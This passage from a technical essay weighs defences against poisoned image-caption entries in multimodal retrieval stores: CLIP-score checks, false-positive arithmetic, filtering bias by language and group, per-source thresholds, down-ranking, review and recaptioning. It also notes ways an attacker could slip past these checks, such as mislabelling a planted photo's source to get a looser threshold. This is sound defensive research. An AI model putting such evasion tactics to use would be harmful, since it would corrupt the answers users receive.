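| Product | A steel flask | "Holds 600 ml, dishwasher safe, five-year guarantee" | The text lists features, not appearance |
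| Medical | A chest X-ray | "Heart mildly enlarged, unchanged since March" | A general encoder hardly represents the finding, and the March scan is elsewhere |
| Mistake | Port Ellery lighthouse | "Keeper's cottage, Carrow Point" | A volunteer attached the wrong caption |

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on news and product pages. The study filtered 12.8 million image-text pairs from the web, keeping the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity, as curators of training data often do. Pairs from well-known news sites, especially those from the United States and Britain, passed more often than average, but pairs from the broader category of news and media sites passed less often. CLIP learned from web text, so it may recognise a president but not a local councillor.

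Most of the 20 sites with the highest pass rates were shops or sellers of stock photographs, but an ordinary shop with less careful listings may have a much lower pass rate.

Missing and generic alt text is common. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9% had text that described nothing, such as "blank". *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) gives "Italien - Ligurien" and "Image Not Found" as examples of web captions. If an entry has no caption, the check has nothing to compare the image with, and the operator has to decide whether to let all such entries through or hold them all back.

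Accidental errors survive even in filtered data. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 pairs from LAION by hand and found that the image and caption were unrelated in 3.7% of them. LAION's own annotators had found far fewer. Maini and colleagues attributed most of the unrelated pairs to missing image links, so some may have matched when LAION scored them and stopped matching when a website replaced the picture. A store that keeps links instead of copies could pick up mismatches the same way, without anyone editing its entries.

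These studies count flagging an accidentally wrong caption as a false alarm, because nobody planted the entry. The operator may still want to know about the mistake.

### How much the source matters

Li and colleagues ran *VDC*, the check that asks questions about each image, on data from several sources. Their results show how much the false positive rate depends on where the text came from:

| Source | What the text is | Clean pairs flagged |
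|---|---|---|
| COCO | Descriptions that people wrote for each photograph | 10–11% |
| Flickr30k | Descriptions that people wrote for each photograph | 15.8% |
| CC3M | Alt text from web pages | 31% |
| CIRR | Notes on how a wanted picture differs from a given one | 65.5% |

The check flagged about three times as many pairs with web text as with purpose-written descriptions. Some of the 31% may be real mismatches, since Li and colleagues count every pair they didn't poison as clean. CIRR is an extreme case because its text isn't meant to describe a single picture, but a store can contain similar text, such as "same jacket in navy".

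There is less evidence for medical data. One of Li and colleagues' test sets mixes COCO photographs with chest X-rays and their reports. On that set, *VDC* flagged 7.8% of the clean pairs and TraceGuard, their own method, removed 16.2%. They don't give separate figures for the X-rays.

### What a 5% false positive rate means

Suppose a store holds 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are poisoned. A check catches 90% of the poisoned entries and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It then raises 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, and the share of flags that are right is

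$$\frac{0.90 \times 100}{0.90 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{90}{50{,}085} \approx 0.18\%$$

Only about one flag in 556 points to a poisoned entry. For half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than 90 honest entries, a false positive rate of 0.009%. In Li and colleagues' tests, TraceGuard had a rate that low against three of the 19 attacks and caught all the poison in those three, but its false positive rate averaged 5.4% across all 19.

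Checking at retrieval makes a flag more likely to be correct if an attacker is targeting questions that users ask, because poisoned entries then make up a far larger share of the results than of the whole store. If one retrieved entry in 100 were poisoned, about 15% of the same check's flags would be correct.

However, false alarms at retrieval can remove answers. If the system retrieves five honest entries and the check wrongly rejects each with an independent 5% probability, the chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Losing one of five photographs of a red lantern room does little harm. But if only one of the five shows the room, the check removes the answer for 5% of such questions.

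If errors were independent, 41% of queries would lose at least one of five entries at the 10% rate for COCO, and 84% would at the 31% rate for CC3M. But the errors probably aren't independent, because results for one question often come from the same source. The average over a whole store can therefore hide a group of users whose questions nearly always lose some evidence.

An operator can't do this arithmetic for most published defences, because the studies leave out at least one of the two rates. Li and colleagues report both for every filter they tested, as do Zhu and colleagues in their original tests of *VDC* and Ha and colleagues for the checks they ran against their own attack. Edemacu and Shokri compared score distributions without running a filter, so they report neither rate. Liang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues in their medical study, and the study that trained CLIP to return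 aeroplanes for sheep report how well their filters worked against the attack, but not how many honest entries the filters removed.

Even a reported false positive rate may only reflect how the threshold was set. Ha and colleagues chose their threshold so that it would flag 5% of honest entries. Li and colleagues' results for the CLIPScore filter are consistent with a rule that always discards the lowest-scoring 5% of the data. Such a rule keeps the false positive rate near 5% whether the captions are good or bad, so the rate doesn't show how the filter would behave with a fixed threshold on a new source. The rates for *VDC* are more informative because its cutoff is fixed and the flagged share varies.

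### Whose entries get lost

Almost everything researchers know about who loses out comes from training data, where filters are much harsher than a retrieval check would be. One of the strongest baselines in DataComp, a benchmark for methods of choosing training pairs, keeps only the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score. Exclusion rates from such filters don't carry over to a check that flags the lowest-scoring 5%, but a group whose captions score low on average will probably be overrepresented in that 5% too.

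Pass rates differ greatly by language. Hong and colleagues found that English pairs made up 35.5% of their sample and that 48% of them passed. Across all languages 30% of pairs passed, so the rate for the other languages together must have been about 20%. Spanish, Dutch, French and other western European languages had pass rates closest to English, which makes sense because CLIP learned mainly from English text.

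Pairs from non-Western websites also passed less often. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the difference between Western and non-Western countries shrank but didn't always disappear.

The results for groups of people are more mixed. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Hong and colleagues also used face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of people in about 11,000 photographs. Photographs of faces judged male outnumbered those judged female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after. Older women passed less often than older men, and younger men less often than younger women. Yet captions that mentioned "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. In a separate test that grouped faces by CLIP's embeddings, those nearest to reference photographs of Asian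 people passed least often and those nearest to photographs of Black people most often, so the filter doesn't simply favour the largest group.

Hong and colleagues don't claim that how CLIP represents a group causes these differences. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. An operator loses the entries either way, so the cause matters less to them than the effect.

Similarity filters have a different bias on images that contain text. In 20.7% of the LAION pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted, printed words were the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. The filters tend to keep such pairs because CLIP can recognize printed words. Maini and colleagues wanted to remove them from the training data, so their method paints over any text in the image, scores the pair again and drops the lower-scoring half. An operator might borrow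 the masking step to stop printed words from raising a caption's similarity score. But masking would turn a photograph of a bus timetable into a blank board, and the tourist office would lose one of its most useful entries.

CLIP scores also favour typical pictures. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that, among synthetic images of ten simple classes, the pairs CLIP scored highest clustered around the most standard views. A lighthouse photographed from inside the lantern room would presumably score lower than one photographed from the sea.

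### What training sets lose

CLIP filtering became standard because it works on the usual tests. Later studies found that it also throws away useful pairs.

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated all 128 million captions in one DataComp pool into English and rescored the image-caption pairs with a model built for choosing data, which did better than CLIP. Only about two-thirds of the top-scoring images with original captions also ranked among the best with translated ones. English captions make up about a third of the raw pool but dominate the pairs chosen by original caption. When pairs were chosen by translated caption, most had captions first written in other languages.

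They then trained a model on each selection. The table shows the average score over 38 tasks, in percent:

| Captions used to choose the pairs | Captions used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 35.0 |
| Original | Translated | 33.1 |
| Translated | Translated | 35.9 |
| Either | Translated where chosen that way, otherwise original | 36.4 |

In the second row, which is the control, translating the captions after choosing the pairs made the model worse, so the gain in the third row comes from the pairs that the first filter had discarded. Many of those pairs showed things that rarely appear in English captions, such as a *kiji*, the national bird of Japan. On photographs of everyday objects from around the world, accuracy rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa.

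Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared three sets of five billion English image-caption pairs. One was filtered with CLIP, one was filtered with a classifier trained to spot mismatches, and one was a random sample. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on standard tests, most of which use Western pictures. But on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from different countries, both filtered sets did worse than the random one, so replacing CLIP with another model didn't remove the problem.

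These losses amount to a few points of accuracy spread over many tasks. They would be more concentrated in a retrieval store, because a user asking about a *yalı*, a Turkish waterside house, needs the one entry that shows it.

### Setting thresholds by source

The simplest remedy is to give each source its own threshold. Suppose the tourist office's store has 8,000 photographs and 2,000 scanned leaflets, and leaflets generally score lower. A single threshold of 0.22 might flag 5% of the photographs and 30% of the leaflets, or 1,000 entries in total. If the office lowers the leaflet threshold to 0.14 so that only 5% of leaflets are flagged, the total falls to 500.

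Li and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned data suggest how much it could help to filter each source separately. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs when they ran it on one source at a time, but 20% when they mixed four sources in equal amounts. The losses from the mixture were uneven, at 5.7% of the pairs from one part of COCO and 41.4% of those from CC3M. CC3M was also one of the sources they tested alone, and there it lost 10% at most. TraceGuard ranks pairs against the rest of the data instead of using a fixed similarity threshold, but a shared threshold would probably cause the same kind of imbalance.

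*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests different levels of filtering for different subgroups. It also warns that a model which repeatedly selects its own data tends to keep data that matches what it has already learned. An operator who sets each new threshold based on the entries that passed the last one could introduce a similar bias.

Setting a separate threshold for each source takes work. At 200 pairs per source, an operator with forty sources has to check 8,000 pairs by hand, and has to repeat the scoring after every change of encoder. Even two versions of CLIP need different thresholds. To keep the top 30% of DataComp's pool, the threshold was 0.281 for the smaller model and 0.243 for the larger.

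Using a separate threshold for each source also creates a security risk. A planted photograph that scores 0.17 would fail the check for photographs, but it would pass if the uploader labeled it a leaflet. The source with the lowest threshold becomes the easiest one for an attacker to exploit, so the operator has to decide which source an entry belongs to instead of trusting the uploader's label.

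### Encoders for the domain

If honest medical reports score low because a general encoder represents them poorly, an encoder trained on scans and reports should separate good pairs from bad ones more cleanly. For text in other languages, the operator can use a multilingual encoder or translate each caption before scoring it, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Translation takes little compute and leaves the stored caption unchanged, though they warn that it can be too literal and lose the writer's meaning.

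A specialised encoder needs thousands of trustworthy pairs from the same field, and an operator who has that many may need a check less. The encoder may also still be weak on the details that matter. Most of the X-ray encoders that Ko and Park tested gave a higher score, in more than a third of cases, to a report that denied a real finding. A store that covers several fields would need several encoders, each with its own thresholds, and a reliable way to send each entry to the right one.

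### Lowering an entry's rank

The operator can also keep a flagged entry and reduce its score. Suppose each flag lowers the score by 10%. In the lighthouse example, the genuine entry scores 0.50, the bicycle with the false caption scores 0.52, and a different lighthouse scores 0.415.

| Entries flagged | Genuine entry | Bicycle | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.52 | Bicycle |
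| Bicycle only | 0.50 | 0.468 | Genuine entry |
| Genuine entry only | 0.45 | 0.52 | Bicycle |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.468 | Bicycle |

A false alarm now does much less harm when there is no attack. Without the bicycle in the store, the genuine entry still ranks first at 0.45, whereas deletion would have put the wrong lighthouse first.

Lowering a suspect entry's score instead of removing it leaves any poison in the store. The penalty helps only if an honest entry scores nearly as high, and an attacker who expects it can aim for a larger lead. If no genuine entry answers the question, the poisoned one still ranks first. *Semantic Shield* similarly gives poorly matched pairs less weight, but during encoder training, where one pair among thousands rarely determines the outcome.

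### Sending flags to people

A person can see at once that "header-image-3" is harmless, but the number of flags makes manual review slow. At 30 seconds per flag, one reviewer would need about 417 hours, or ten working weeks, to check the 50,085 flags from the million-entry store and find 90 poisoned entries.

A second check could shorten the list. If it also caught 90% of poisoned entries and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, and its errors were independent of the first check's, 81 poisoned and about 2,500 honest entries would remain. Reviewing them would take under 22 hours, and about 3% would be poisoned. The second check should fail for different reasons than the first. For example, it could generate a new description of the image and flag only captions that contradict it. This would clear many captions that are generic or list product features, since a picture of a flask doesn't contradict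 a five-year guarantee. It would clear fewer honest mistakes, because those also contradict the image.

The operator could also wait to review a flagged entry until the system first retrieves it. Many entries in a large store may never be retrieved, so nobody would have to review them. The first user whose query retrieves a flagged entry would have to wait for the review or get an answer without that entry.

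Reviewers can tell from a photograph whether it shows a bicycle, but not whether the woman at a lectern is the councillor named in the caption. Expertise doesn't always help either. In Yang and colleagues' study, two medical students looking for altered reports did poorly when only two in 200 were false. A reviewer who can look up the original news story or hospital record is much better placed than one who sees only the image and its caption.

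### Replacing the caption

The operator can have a model write a new caption instead of judging the stored one. This removes any false claim planted in the text. For the genuine lighthouse photograph with the false caption, "green" would disappear and the new caption would probably be "a white lighthouse with a red lantern room above the sea".

It would also remove "Port Ellery", because a captioner can't know the name of an obscure lighthouse, the date of a photograph or the identity of a councillor unless the picture shows them. People often search for these details. A visitor who asks about the Port Ellery lighthouse could get a picture of any white lighthouse on the coast. In the *mRAG* tests, where a small model wrote the captions, searching only the captions found the right article far less often than searching images and article text together.

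*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* measured part of this loss. Generated captions matched their images better than web captions did, but they were less varied. Filtering the web captions by CLIP score also reduced variety, measured by the number of different three-word sequences. The best results came from keeping the original caption when the pair scored well and generating a new one when it didn't, provided the new pair passed the threshold.

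A store could use the same rule, removing a flagged entry's caption but keeping the entry. In the store of a million entries, this would remove 90 planted captions and 49,995 honest ones. The news photographs would be affected most, because their captions are the most likely to consist of names and dates. The rule would also leave a false caption in place whenever the pair scores well, as Edemacu and Shokri's captions do. If the picture itself has been edited, a new caption can't repair it.

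One compromise is to have the retriever search the stored caption, so searches for "Port Ellery" would still work, but give the generator only the image and the generated caption. A false stored caption could still help the genuine photograph get retrieved, but the generator would receive an image of a red lantern room and no text contradicting it. However, the generator couldn't confirm which lighthouse was pictured, so an attacker could still attach the right name to a photograph of the wrong one. None of these studies tested this arrangement.
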